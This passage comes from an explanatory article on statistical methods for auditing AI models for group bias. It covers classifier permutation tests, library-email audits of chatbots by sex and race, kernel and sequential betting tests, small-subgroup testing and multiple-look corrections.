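3. Train and test XGBoost on the shuffled labels, using each run once as the test data, and record the average accuracy.
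4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled accuracies, and count how many are at least as high as the real 19.76%.

The usual permutation formula then gives the p-value, and the overlapping training data can't cause a false alarm. The test requires 4,995 training runs, but each uses a table of only 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Because 3.09 is the largest of 18 race margins, a stricter version would recalculate all 18 on every shuffle and compare 3.09 with the largest margin from each shuffle.

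Wang and colleagues have published their code and analysis files. Until somebody runs such a test, "no detectable differentiation by race" is too strong a description of Ministral's public answers. Even if the test rejected independence, it would not show how the answers differ, and the researchers searched only Llama's answers for the words responsible.

### What the audit could not see

The classifiers' only inputs were the frequencies of 50 words. If a model gave one group the correct population of a city and another group a wrong figure, in otherwise identical sentences, these frequencies would be the same and no classifier using them could tell the groups apart. They also wouldn't show whether password-recovery steps work or whether a recommended book exists. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and call their protocol a first screen that cannot establish equitable service.

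This limits their comparison with human librarians. They cite a 2006 study by Shachaf and Horowitz, in which librarians gave less complete and less courteous answers to emails signed with African American or Arab-sounding names. That study graded service quality, so a null result for word counts does not show that the models did better than the librarians.

The researchers removed titles such as "Ms." from the answers but left senders' names in. This probably didn't affect the result, because the classifier used only the 50 most frequent words, and no single name is likely to appear in enough answers to be one of them. With a larger vocabulary or an embedding, a classifier could use the names to identify the groups.

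The race labels, by contrast, make differences harder to find. The researchers drew first names without regard to race, so only surnames carried information about it, and many surnames are common in several groups. Suppose 40% of senders labeled Black and 20% of those labeled white have a surname from a certain list, and a model answers senders with those surnames completely differently from everyone else. Even the best possible classifier would then guess the label correctly only 60% of the time. One of the six groups was "Two or More Races", which hardly any surname indicates.

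### The audit as a protocol

An auditor repeating the study could fix every choice before collecting any answers. The numbers below are for three models and two settings.

| Choice | 2026 audit | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Three classifiers for each attribute, 36 tests in all | One test for sex and one for race per model and setting, 12 in all, each at 0.05/12 = 0.0042 |
| Emails | New question, institution and role for each name | 400 emails, each sent under eight names: one woman's and one man's from each of four racial groups |
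| Names | Race label drawn from surname statistics | Names that people reliably associate with a group, each full name used once |
| Masking | Titles removed, names kept | Placeholders for names and titles, greetings kept |
| Features | 50 content words | 200 words, the length of the answer and a specified embedding |
| Data split | Each run tested in turn | 200 emails for training and 200 for testing, with all eight answers to an email in the same half |
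| Classifier | Three, all tested | The best on the training half, then held fixed |
| p-value | t-test on five accuracies | 4,999 shuffles with a specified random seed |
| Control | None | A planted difference that the test has to find |

Sending the same email under eight names removes a large source of noise. In the 2025 audit, the sender's role had a much clearer effect on the answers than sex or race did, and it also affected how often Llama wrote "Dear". When every name comes with its own role and question, the classifier has to separate the effect of the name from the effects of the role and the question.

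The paired design also determines how the auditor shuffles the labels. For the race test, the auditor shuffles the race labels among the four women who sent the same email, and separately among the four men. For the sex test, the auditor randomly swaps the labels "woman" and "man" within each pair from the same racial group. If names don't affect the model's answers, all these arrangements of labels are equally likely, so the test is exact. The test statistic could be the average probability that the classifier assigns to the sender's true group.

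The held-out half contains 1,600 answers per model and setting, so the binomial standard error of accuracy in predicting sex is 1.25 percentage points. Even with plain accuracy as the test statistic, an accuracy of about 53.3% would be enough to reject independence. Under the 2026 design, the threshold was typically about 55.4%, even though that test used all 2,500 answers.

To plant the difference, the auditor can copy the answers and change some greetings so that "Dear" appears 10 percentage points more often for women. The auditor then runs the complete procedure, including training, on the altered copy. If the procedure fails to reject independence, a null result on the real answers is only weak evidence that they are independent of gender.

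The protocol should also specify what happens after a rejection. The auditor can search the training half for words that separate the groups, then report how often each group received them in the held-out half. This keeps the auditor from testing an explanation on the same answers used to find it.

The auditor needs to check the quality of the answers separately. Librarians who can't see the senders' names could grade a random sample for accuracy and completeness, and the auditor could compare the grades by group. This adds tests, so the auditor has to count them when setting the threshold.

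### A language model as the judge

In OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT, Eloundou and colleagues had a language model judge answers for harmful stereotypes and describe how answers differed between groups. They applied this method to six of OpenAI's models and millions of interactions, covering 66 tasks, two genders and four races. Human ratings supported the judging model's assessments.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* explains that most earlier research concerned institutions that use AI to make decisions about other people, as in résumé screening. The study instead examined how bias affects a chatbot's own users, as the library audits did, and its results were similarly reassuring. Rates of harmful stereotypes were low, as mentioned earlier, and Wang and colleagues note that the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers did not differ significantly by the gender or race that users' names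 suggested.

A judge and a classifier make different mistakes. The judge can recognize a stereotype however it is worded, but it counts only what its instructions describe, and it may be biased. The classifier needs no definition of harm and could find a difference that nobody thought of, such as the word "Dear", but its result doesn't show whether the difference matters.

A judge can detect rare harms with far fewer answers than a classifier needs. Suppose a model gives a demeaning answer to 1% of women and never to men, and the answers are otherwise alike. The best possible classifier would guess the sender's sex correctly 50.5% of the time, and an accuracy test at the 5% level would need about 62,000 held-out answers to have 80% power. A judge that recognized the demeaning answers would find about 12 among 1,250 women and none among 1,250 men. If the answers were unrelated to sex, the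 chance that all 12 went to women would be about 1 in 4,000.

### Findings since the library audits

More recent work suggests that results for names do not carry over to other signs of group membership. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) told GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 to write short messages about energy and climate for a stated gender and age group. All three models wrote more assertively for men and young people, and more warmly and with more traditional themes for women and older people. The gender gap in persuasive language grew when the instructions also specified a theme and a region.

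These models were instructed to tailor the message, so some dependence on the group was to be expected. The librarian models had no such instructions and saw only a name. Islam's results don't contradict the library audits, but they show that models can have strong associations with a group, which an email signature may not bring out.

The choice of cue matters even when the model isn't told to tailor its answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study in which Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group. The cues' effects on the models' responses overlapped only partly, and the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

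Wang and colleagues worry most about dialect as a cue. They cite Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models made positive statements about African Americans when race was explicit, but assigned less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African American English. All the library emails were in standard English. An auditor could rerun the protocol with the same 400 questions, using one name throughout and varying only the dialect.

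## High-dimensional outputs, rare groups and many attributes

A held-out permutation test is as valid for an embedding of 768 numbers as for a single decision, because high dimension does not raise its false alarm rate. But high dimension can destroy the test's power. A classifier that has to search thousands of irrelevant features may learn nothing and give held-out pairs scores that are little better than random numbers. The test then rejects independence only about 5% of the time, even if the outputs depend strongly on the attribute. Rare groups and long lists of attributes also reduce power.

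### Irrelevant features

Many older independence tests use distances. Distance correlation, for example, measures whether people whose outputs are far apart also tend to have attributes that are far apart. Suppose each output has 100 unrelated features with standard deviation 1, and the averages for women and men differ by half a standard deviation in one of them. The squared distance between two people of the same sex averages 200, with a standard deviation of 28. For a woman and a man, the average is 200.25. A method that adds up all 100 features can hardly detect this difference, but a classifier can learn to use only the feature that differs.

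Cai and colleagues tested this in simulations with 1,000 observations. Each variable had 100 to 500 coordinates, and only their first coordinates were related to each other. When the relationship was linear, their classifier test still detected the dependence at 500 coordinates. Distance correlation did surprisingly well below 200 coordinates, but its power then fell sharply. A test based on ranks of distances and another based on mutual information, a general measure of dependence, did much worse.

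Cai and colleagues also tried six kinds of relationship with 100 coordinates each. The classifier's advantage was clearest when one coordinate depended on the logarithm of another's square, a relationship that all three rival tests mostly missed. They attribute the classifier's success in high dimensions mainly to the L1 penalty. The simulations favor such a penalty because all the dependence was in a single pair of coordinates.

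These simulations differ from a fairness audit in using only continuous variables and in requiring a larger search. The classifier had to find the right pair among up to 250,000 pairs of coordinates, whereas an auditor usually has one or a few attributes and has to search only the outputs.

Cai and colleagues also applied the test to the cell data mentioned earlier, which record the activity of 29,717 genes and the accessibility of 143,887 stretches of DNA in each of 11,188 blood cells. About 94% of the entries were zero. The test statistic was −80.95, so R was about 81 standard errors below one half. The three rival tests ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes.

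This shows that the method can handle very large, sparse data, but not that it can find weak dependence. Biologists already expected gene activity to depend on accessible DNA. If the variance corrections were small, a statistic of −80.95 with 5,594 held-out cells implies an R of about 0.06, which means real pairs scored higher than shuffled ones in about 94% of comparisons. In a fairness audit, R may be 0.48, which would put that figure at about 52%.

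### Kernel tests and other learned tests

The rival tests in these simulations were not trained on the data. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2024) compares classifier tests with other tests that are trained. Its best method uses kernels, functions that measure how similar two observations are. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses one kernel for each variable and checks whether people with similar outputs tend to have similar attributes. If the attribute is sex, its kernel can record whether two people have the same sex.

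A standard kernel has the same weakness as distance correlation. In one example, Xu and colleagues added irrelevant dimensions to two dependent variables. A common kernel test detected the dependence easily with four dimensions in total but struggled with 10 or 15. They therefore trained neural networks to extract features for the kernels that maximized the test's estimated power. As in a classifier test, they trained on one part of the data and ran a permutation test on another.

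The trained kernel tests generally beat the classifier tests and the other learned tests on difficult problems. The four datasets were a Gaussian mixture with up to 50 dimensions, a wave pattern, simulated rat brain cells, and wine measurements. None contained text, so the ranking may differ for embeddings. When the dataset was small, some kernel tests that needed no training data also beat tests that split the sample.

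The kernel tests have an advantage partly because they use more shuffles. The classifier tests in the comparison used a single shuffled copy of the data, while HSIC in effect averages over all possible pairings of outputs with attributes. Xu and colleagues prove that this averaging reduces the variance of a closely related statistic. An auditor who prefers a classifier can get part of the benefit by training it on several shuffled copies and ranking the held-out real pairs among all possible pairs, as described earlier.

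Xu and colleagues also warn against pooling the real and shuffled pairs and randomly reassigning the labels "real" and "shuffled". This can give a wrong p-value, because the real and shuffled pairs share outputs and attributes and so are not exchangeable. Shuffling the attributes among people avoids the problem.

In *Deep-testing*, Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou (2026) train a neural network on many simulated datasets, some with dependence and some without, so that it learns to recognize a dependent sample from its scatter plot and 19 standard measures of dependence. Their method had the highest overall power in a comparison with tests based on those 19 measures. It handles only two one-dimensional continuous variables, so an auditor could consider it for testing a score against exact age, but not for sex, race or texts.

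As with different types of classifier, the auditor can use the training half to choose among these methods.

### Why no test detects every dependence

Xu and colleagues give an extreme example of hidden dependence, in which the fifteenth decimal place of one number is copied from another. Similarly, a model could give women scores that end in an even digit and men scores that end in an odd one. Anyone could tell a person's sex from the last digit, but the two groups' histograms would look the same. A classifier that treats the score as an ordinary number would almost certainly miss the pattern.

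Adding a check of the last digit solves only this case. Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020), in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*, prove that when the data are continuous, for any sample size and any test with a false alarm rate of at most 5%, there is some dependence of a given size that the test detects hardly more than 5% of the time. Yet a permutation test designed for that dependence would detect it with a moderate sample.

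For example, suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the whole population, half of whom are women. The density of women's scores rises and falls slightly in a wave along this scale, and the density of men's scores does the opposite. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.09. An auditor who knows the wave's frequency and has data on 1,000 people can detect the difference with about 94% power. But if the frequency could be any of ten million, Berrett and colleagues' bound implies that any valid test has at most about 6% power against at least one of them. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so a test that is very sensitive to one can't be very sensitive to all the others.

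Real models are unlikely to treat people differently in such an erratic way, so theorists usually assume that the difference between the joint and product distributions is smooth, meaning that it changes only a little when the output changes a little. They then look for the minimax separation, which is the smallest dependence that some valid test can reliably detect even in the worst case this assumption allows. It shows how much harder the problem becomes as dimensions are added.

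Berrett and colleagues show that a permutation test can detect dependence whose size shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(4s + d)) as the sample size n grows, where d is the number of dimensions and s is the smoothness. In many cases no valid test can do better. With s = 2, halving the detectable dependence takes about 6 times as many people in two dimensions, 23 times as many in 10, and 134 million times as many in 100. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) shows that permutation tests achieve the best possible rate in several settings, so the use of permutations does not explain these large sample sizes.

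Classifiers can still work on embeddings because the dependence often involves only a few features, as with the single word "Dear" in the library audits. Cai and colleagues prove that, when this is the case, the error of a regression with an L1 penalty grows only with the square root of log(d)/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of people. Squaring the number of features, from 500 to 250,000, then only doubles the number of people needed for the same error. The result does not cover differences spread thinly over a whole embedding.

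If outputs fall into categories, no smoothness assumption is necessary, but the required sample grows with the number of categories. According to *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017), the optimal sample size is, up to a constant factor,

max( ℓ₁^(2/3) ℓ₂^(1/3) / ε^(4/3), √(ℓ₁ℓ₂) / ε² )

Here ℓ₁ is the number of output categories, ℓ₂ is the smaller number of attribute categories, and ε is the total variation distance that the test should detect. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) proves that every algorithm needs at least this many people. With two groups and a distance of 0.05, the second term is larger until there are about 320,000 categories. Below that number, a hundredfold increase in categories requires about ten times as many people, and halving the distance requires four times as many. Treating every distinct text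 as its own category would require an impossibly large sample, so the auditor has to reduce the texts to features first.

Even a perfect classifier can't detect arbitrarily small differences. With 1,000 held-out people and small variance corrections, R must be about 0.032 below one half for the test to have 80% power at the 5% level. That corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.03 to 0.06 between the joint and product distributions, depending on the shape of the dependence.

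### How a small group weakens the signal

The distance between the joint and the product distribution also depends on the group sizes. Let π be the group share, the fraction of the audit sample that belongs to the smaller of two groups. Let p₁ be the distribution of outputs in that group and p₀ that in the other. The distribution of outputs in the whole sample is then πp₁ + (1 − π)p₀.

A real pair with output o and the smaller group's label has probability πp₁(o). A shuffled pair has probability π[πp₁(o) + (1 − π)p₀(o)]. The difference is

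π(1 − π)[p₁(o) − p₀(o)]

For the larger group, the difference is the same with the opposite sign. The total variation distance is half the sum of all absolute differences, and the two groups contribute equally to that sum. If d now stands for the total variation distance between the two groups' outputs, which is half the sum of |p₁(o) − p₀(o)|, the result is

distance between joint and product = 2π(1 − π)d

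Suppose d is 0.10, as when a model approves 45% of one group and 55% of the other. If the groups are the same size, the distance between the joint and product distributions is 0.05. If the smaller group makes up 5% of the sample, the distance is only 0.0095, even though d is still 0.10. The best possible classifier then tells real pairs from shuffled ones with 50.5% accuracy, compared with 52.5% for equal groups.

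Shuffling changes very few pairs when a group is rare. A cyclic shift leaves a pair unchanged when two neighbors on the list belong to the same group, which has probability π² + (1 − π)², where π is the rare group's share of the list. For a 5% group, this is 0.0025 + 0.9025, so 90.5% of the shifted pairs are identical to the original pairs.

### How cancellation recovers some of the power

The signal in this example is 5.3 times weaker for the 5% group than for equal groups, but the auditor needs only about 5.3 times as many people because the noise also falls. If the noise stayed the same, the auditor would need 5.3², or about 28, times as many. Unchanged pairs have the same score in the real and shuffled lists, so they cancel when the auditor subtracts one average from the other. With 1,000 held-out people, only about 95 pairs differ, and the variance of the difference falls in proportion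 to π(1 − π).

A permutation test that uses only the average score of the real pairs has the same advantage. For a yes/no decision, it has essentially the same power as a direct comparison of the two approval rates. The remaining loss of power comes from the smaller group having few people, which no choice of statistic can fix.

The table shows how many held-out people this permutation test needs for 80% power at the 5% level. These numbers apply when the model approves about half of the applicants, the two groups' approval rates differ by 10 percentage points, and the classifier has learned which group is approved more often.

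| Group share | Distance between joint and product | Shifted pairs left unchanged | Held-out people needed | People in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 50% | 620 | 310 |
| 20% | 0.032 | 68% | 970 | 190 |
| 5% | 0.0095 | 90.5% | 3,300 | 160 |
| 1% | 0.0020 | 98% | 15,600 | 160 |

As one group becomes rarer, the total sample needed rises steeply, but the number of people needed from that group falls by about half, because the larger group's rate becomes almost exactly known. A sample of 10,000 people with 40 from the smaller group therefore gives a weaker test than a sample of 620 people divided equally.

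The Gaussian p-value requires that the variance σ² not be too close to zero, a condition that can fail when most pairs cancel. In that case, σ² can't exceed 2π(1 − π), because positions lie between 0 and 1 and only the changed pairs contribute. This limit is 0.095 for a 5% group and about 0.02 for a 1% group. With 1,000 held-out people, noise in the estimate σ̂² makes values below about 0.02 unreliable, and only about 10 people would belong to the 1% group, too few for a normal approximation. The Gaussian p-value is therefore unsuitable for the 1% group, but the permutation test has neither problem.

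### Sampling equal numbers from each group

If the auditor can choose whom to include, drawing equal numbers from each group gives the test more power. For example, if one group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 held-out people contains about 50 of its members. If the two groups' approval rates are 45% and 55%, the 10-point gap is 1.4 standard errors, and the test has about 39% power. With 500 people from each group, the same gap is 3.2 standard errors, and power rises to about 93%.

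An auditor can sample equal numbers of people from each group without causing false alarms, as long as the sampling is random within each group. Independence means that both groups have the same distribution of outputs, and that doesn't depend on how many people the auditor samples from each. But the classifier's accuracy then applies to the balanced sample, not to the population that uses the system.

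The auditor shouldn't balance the held-out half by discarding records from the larger group, because this makes the estimates less precise. With 100 people in the smaller group and 1,900 in the larger, the difference between two approval rates near 50% has a standard error of 5.1 percentage points. Discarding 1,800 records to equalize the groups raises it to 7.1 points. For training, the auditor can get the effect of balance by weighting members of the smaller group more heavily.

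Sampling more people from the larger group reduces the number needed from the smaller group, but only up to a point. Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015) worked out the best possible trade-off for outputs with many categories in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*. With 10,000 categories and a total variation distance of 0.25 between the groups, their formula implies that increasing the larger group's sample from 2,500 to 10,000 people halves the number needed from the smaller group, but increasing it from 10,000 to a million doesn't reduce that number further.

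### Searching combinations of attributes

Combining attributes creates many small groups. With 10 yes/no attributes, an auditor can define 59,049 groups by requiring, excluding or ignoring each attribute. With 30 attributes, there are about 206 trillion. Checking one attribute at a time is not enough, as shown by the earlier example in which only Black men and white women were accepted.

In a milder version, a model approves 60% of Black men and white women but 40% of Black women and white men, and all four groups are equally large. Its approval rate is still 50% for each sex and each race, so neither attribute alone helps predict its decisions. But someone who guesses "approved" for Black men and white women and "rejected" for everyone else is right 60% of the time.

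Kearns and colleagues prove that this connection between prediction and auditing is general. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants. A subgroup makes up a share α of them, and its approval rate is higher than the overall rate by β. If we guess "approved" for everyone in the subgroup and "rejected" for everyone else, we are right with probability

1/2 + 2αβ

In the example, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, which gives an accuracy of 60%. Conversely, if some rule predicts the decisions from the protected attributes with accuracy 1/2 + γ, the people for whom it predicts approval form a subgroup with αβ = γ/2. Finding a subgroup that the model treats differently is therefore the same task as finding a rule that predicts the model's decisions from the protected attributes.

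Learning theorists call this task weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means no rule has to fit the data perfectly, and "weak" means the learner only has to beat chance by some margin if a better rule exists. The task is hard even for simple rules, such as "Black and female and over 50" or a weighted sum of attributes with a cut-off. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations for which no algorithm can reliably audit all such subgroups in a reasonable time.

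This result concerns the worst case, and practical learning methods often succeed on problems that are hard in theory. Kearns and colleagues used fast regressions to search data on communities and crime for unfairly treated groups, considering every group that can be defined by a cut-off on a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes.

The hardness result limits a classifier test's power but does not change its false alarm rate. A search that finds no subgroup may have missed one that the learning method could not find. Any subgroup found in the training half still has to be confirmed on the held-out half because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong if the auditor may define that group afterwards. A single held-out test needs no correction for the thousands of groups the search considered.

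To estimate a rate for every combination of d attributes to within ε, Kearns and colleagues need a sample proportional to d/ε², even though the number of combinations grows exponentially with d. However, their guarantee for a search applies to a group's share of the population (α) multiplied by its gap (β), which gives small groups little weight. A gap of 50 percentage points for 1% of the population counts the same as a gap of one point for half of it.

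The classifier test has the same weakness. For a yes/no decision, αβ equals π(1 − π) times the gap between the subgroup and everyone else, which is half the distance between the joint and product distributions. A test of all combinations at once can therefore overlook severe treatment of a very small group.

### Testing small groups one at a time

An auditor can test each subgroup separately to avoid giving small groups too little weight. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that adapts to the subgroup's size. It compares the subgroup's rate of positive decisions with the rate among everyone else, using the counts of positive and negative decisions inside and outside the subgroup.

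If all four counts are at least 30, the procedure uses a Wald test, which divides the difference in rates by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian test, which starts with a flat prior that treats all combinations of the four underlying probabilities as equally plausible, then updates it with the counts. The auditor draws many values of the difference from the updated distribution and rejects equality if zero falls outside the middle 95% of them.

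The procedure also shows when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If 30% of all decisions are negative, the test finds a disadvantage in a group of 10 only if at least six of its members receive negative decisions. The minimum rises to eight if the overall rate is 40%, and to nine if it is 50%. If the rate is 90%, even a group of 34 is too small, because the chance that all 34 are rejected is 2.8%, which is not low enough to be significant. Ferrara and colleagues call this the resolution limit. It is especially restrictive in hiring, where most applicants are rejected.

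The Bayesian test does not guarantee a false alarm rate of 5%. Suppose a model gives negative decisions to 30% of every group, and the auditor knows this rate almost exactly from a large comparison group. For a group of 10, the test rejects equality if six or more decisions are negative, which happens by chance 4.7% of the time, or if none are, which happens 2.8% of the time. The false alarm rate is therefore 7.5%. At an overall rate of 50%, it is only about 2%. An auditor who needs a guarantee can use an exact test that shuffles group membership between the subgroup and everyone else. With the 5% divided equally between the two directions, this test would require seven negative decisions out of 10 instead of six.

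Ferrara and colleagues compared their procedure with a fixed threshold that flags any gap above 10 percentage points. They used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and Adult, a dataset of census incomes. They randomly divided each dataset 20 times, training and auditing a model each time. In one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half of the divisions, but their procedure never found a significant difference. In a large Adult group, the gap stayed below the threshold but was statistically significant.

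A statistically significant difference is not necessarily a fairness violation. In a very large group, a gap of half a percentage point can be significant whether or not it matters.

Testing every group separately also brings back the problem of multiple tests. The COMPAS data have six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which give 83 possible groups when combinations of two and three attributes are included. If the model treated all of them equally, about four would still appear significant at the 5% level. To correct for this, the auditor can shuffle the complete sets of attributes among people and compare the largest standardized gap in the real data with the largest one from each shuffle, as in the stricter version of the library test.

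An audit can combine the two approaches by running one classifier test on all attributes together, to find patterns that nobody thought to list, and separate tests on a short list of small groups chosen in advance. If each approach has a false alarm rate of at most 2.5%, the overall rate is at most 5%. To test groups below their resolution limit, the auditor needs data from more people. Collecting it from production logs may take months, but with constructed queries the auditor can write as many requests as necessary for every combination of attributes, provided there are enough different names.

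## Repeated looks, tuned tests and selected data

The p-values in the previous sections are valid if the auditor chose the test and the sample before seeing any results. An auditor can easily break this rule without noticing, by rerunning the test every month, trying another classifier when the first finds nothing, or using records that arrived because somebody complained. Repeating or tuning a test causes false alarms even when the records are a random sample. Selected records can lead to a fair model being flagged even when the test works as intended.

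### Testing again every month

If an auditor adds each month's applicants to the file, tests the whole file at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant result, each new test raises the overall probability of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports the resulting false-alarm rates for cancer trials, whose organizers often analyzed the accumulating results every four to six months.

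| Number of looks | False alarm rate with each look at 5% | Level per look that keeps the overall rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

After 100 looks the false alarm rate is 37%, and an auditor who never stops looking is certain to reject eventually. These figures assume normally distributed data and equal numbers of new people between looks, but Pocock found broadly similar results for other data. A year of monthly tests, each on all the data so far, has a false alarm rate of about 20%. If each test uses only that month's applicants, the tests share no data and the rate is 46%.

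The last column of the table gives Pocock's remedy, a stricter significance level at every look. In his example, a lymphoma trial, 34% of patients responded to one drug combination and 53% to another, with a p-value of 0.04 at the fifth and last look. With five looks, the p-value had to be below 0.0158, so he judged the difference interesting but inconclusive.

This remedy works only if the auditor fixes the number of looks in advance. For monitoring without a planned end, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, tried a correction that halves the significance level at each look. With an overall level of 5%, the first look uses 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. But the level falls to 0.0012% by the twelfth look, and a permutation test then needs about 82,000 shuffles before it can reject at all.

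An auditor who gets a p-value of 0.08, asks for 500 more records and tests again has looked twice, which is easy to miss. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* (2016) notes that researchers often regard adding data like this as a legitimate way to increase power.

### Betting against independence

Another remedy lets the auditor check the results as often as they like. The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and repeatedly bets that the classifier can distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones for people not yet in its training data. If outputs and attribute are independent, the bets are fair and the capital does not tend to grow. The capital multiplies if the classifier keeps predicting correctly. For a test at the 5% level, the auditor rejects independence as soon as the capital reaches 20.

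The number 20 comes from Ville's inequality. In a fair game that starts with a capital of 1, no betting strategy can raise the average capital above 1. If a strategy had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, an auditor who stopped on reaching 20 would have more than 1 on average, which is impossible. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however long the game lasts.

*E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) notes that one divided by the capital is a valid, if conservative, p-value, so a capital of 50 corresponds to 0.02. The auditor can also multiply the capital from successive batches of data. If one audit ends with a capital of 4 and a second audit, on new people, ends with 6, the combined capital is 24, which is enough to reject independence at the 5% level. This holds even if the auditor ran the second audit only because the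 first looked promising.

### A sequential classifier test

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, turned the classifier test into such a game. It takes two people at a time:

1. Take the next two people, with the real pairs (O₁, A₁) and (O₂, A₂).
2. Swap their attributes to get the shuffled pairs (O₁, A₂) and (O₂, A₁).
3. Score all four pairs with a classifier trained only on earlier people.
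4. Calculate the payoff, f = ½ [s(O₁, A₁) + s(O₂, A₂) − s(O₁, A₂) − s(O₂, A₁)], where s is the classifier score.
5. Multiply the capital by 1 + λf, where λ is the share of the capital that the auditor staked beforehand.
6. Reject independence if the capital has reached 20. Otherwise, add the four pairs to the training data, update the classifier and the stake, and return to step 1.

Under independence, the two people were equally likely to have had each other's attributes. Swapping the attributes reverses the sign of f, so a gain and an equal loss are equally likely. The game is fair even if the classifier is bad, because the classifier and the stake depend only on past data.

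The stake starts at zero and never exceeds half the capital. An updating rule called Online Newton Step raises it after gains and lowers it after losses, so little capital is at risk if the classifier has learned nothing. The test doesn't need a separate training half, because each person's data is used first for testing and then for training.

Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the sample has equal numbers of each. If two successive people have the same sex or the same decision, swapping their sexes changes nothing, so the auditor's capital stays the same. The auditor gains when the pair is an approved man and a declined woman, which happens in 18% of pairs, and loses when it is a declined man and an approved woman, which happens in 8%.

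The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the payoffs. The ideal classifier's scores are all close to one half, so each gain or loss is only about a tenth of the stake. Even with the largest allowed stake, the capital takes nearly 1,300 people on average to reach 20. If the auditor rounds each score to 0 or 1, every gain or loss equals the full stake, and the average falls to a little over 300 people with a stake of about 39%. A direct comparison of the two approval rates, with the sample size fixed in advance, needs about 190 people for 80% power. A test that can be stopped at any time therefore needs more people, at least for simple outputs.

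Podkopaev and Ramdas compared their classifier test with a sequential version of HSIC, the kernel test described earlier. In simulations, the kernel test did better when the two variables were coordinates of a random point on a sphere, so that the dependence was spread over all their values. The classifier tests did better when the dependence followed a fine wave pattern. They also used pairs of handwritten digits that were either chosen at random or always showed the same digit. Both tests controlled false alarms, but the kernel test needed about twice as much data to detect the dependence in every run. These results favor classifiers for images with a clear structure, but they don't show which test is better for chatbot answers.

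The sequential test can also handle changes over time. If a lender's approval rate and its share of female applicants both rise in June, approval and sex are dependent in the pooled records even if they are independent within each month, so an ordinary permutation test would reject independence. The sequential test avoids this problem by swapping attributes only between successive people, as long as both applied under the same conditions.

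If the budget runs out before the capital reaches 20, the auditor can make one last attempt: draw a random number U between 0 and 1, and reject if the capital is at least 20U. With a capital of 8, the chance of rejection is 40%. Chugg et al. and Podkopaev and Ramdas both describe this step, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. The auditor can do it only once, and may find it hard to explain to a court why a random number decided the outcome.

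### Stopping early to clear a model

A betting test can reject independence but can't confirm it, so to clear a model, the auditor first has to say how large a gap is tolerable. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, query the model about a fixed pool of people in random order. After each answer, they compare how well the data fit a gap in approval rates within the tolerance with how well they fit a larger gap, and they stop when one fits clearly better. When a model's gap was near the tolerance, the audit was often still inconclusive after a realistic number of queries. Pitsiorlas and colleagues caution that their stopping limits are practical choices, without an exact guarantee on error rates.

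In the test by Chugg and colleagues, the auditor plays two betting games, one for each group, betting that the group's average output is higher than the other's by more than the tolerance. Rejecting when the capital in either game reaches 40 guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5%. Because the bets concern averages, the test would miss a difference in spread alone.

### Trying several tests on the held-out half

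An auditor who trains five classifiers for each of four attributes and tests them all on the held-out half has run 20 tests. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The actual chance is lower because classifiers trained on the same people tend to agree, but it is still well above 5%.

After a disappointing result, an auditor might mask more names, drop very short answers or change the age bands, and then test again. Each version counts as a test, even if it never appears in the report. Once the auditor uses results from the held-out half to make a choice, that half becomes training data.

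If the auditor is choosing only the classifier, cross-validation within the training half is enough. For wider choices, the auditor can divide the sample into three parts. With 4,000 people, the auditor might use 1,600 for training, 800 to compare classifiers, masking rules and attributes, and 1,600 for a single final test. The auditor can make any number of comparisons on the second part without invalidating the final p-value. But if the auditor selects age from these comparisons and tests only age, the final test provides no evidence about sex or race.

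An auditor who wants an answer for every attribute can correct for multiple tests as in the library audits, here by testing each attribute at the 0.05/20 = 0.0025 level. Tests based on betting offer other options. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies audits that follow several groups or data streams at once, with a separate betting game for each. The usual correction for ten games is to reject when the wealth in any one of them reaches 200 instead of 20.

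Rejecting when the average capital reaches 20 is never slower, because a single game at 200 already brings the average of ten to 20. If the games use independent data, the auditor can instead multiply their capitals. The better choice depends on how many groups the model treats differently:

| Capital in ten games | Average | Product | Which rule rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in every game | 3 | 59,049 | Product |
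| 250 in one game, 0.5 in the other nine | 25.5 | 0.5 | Average |

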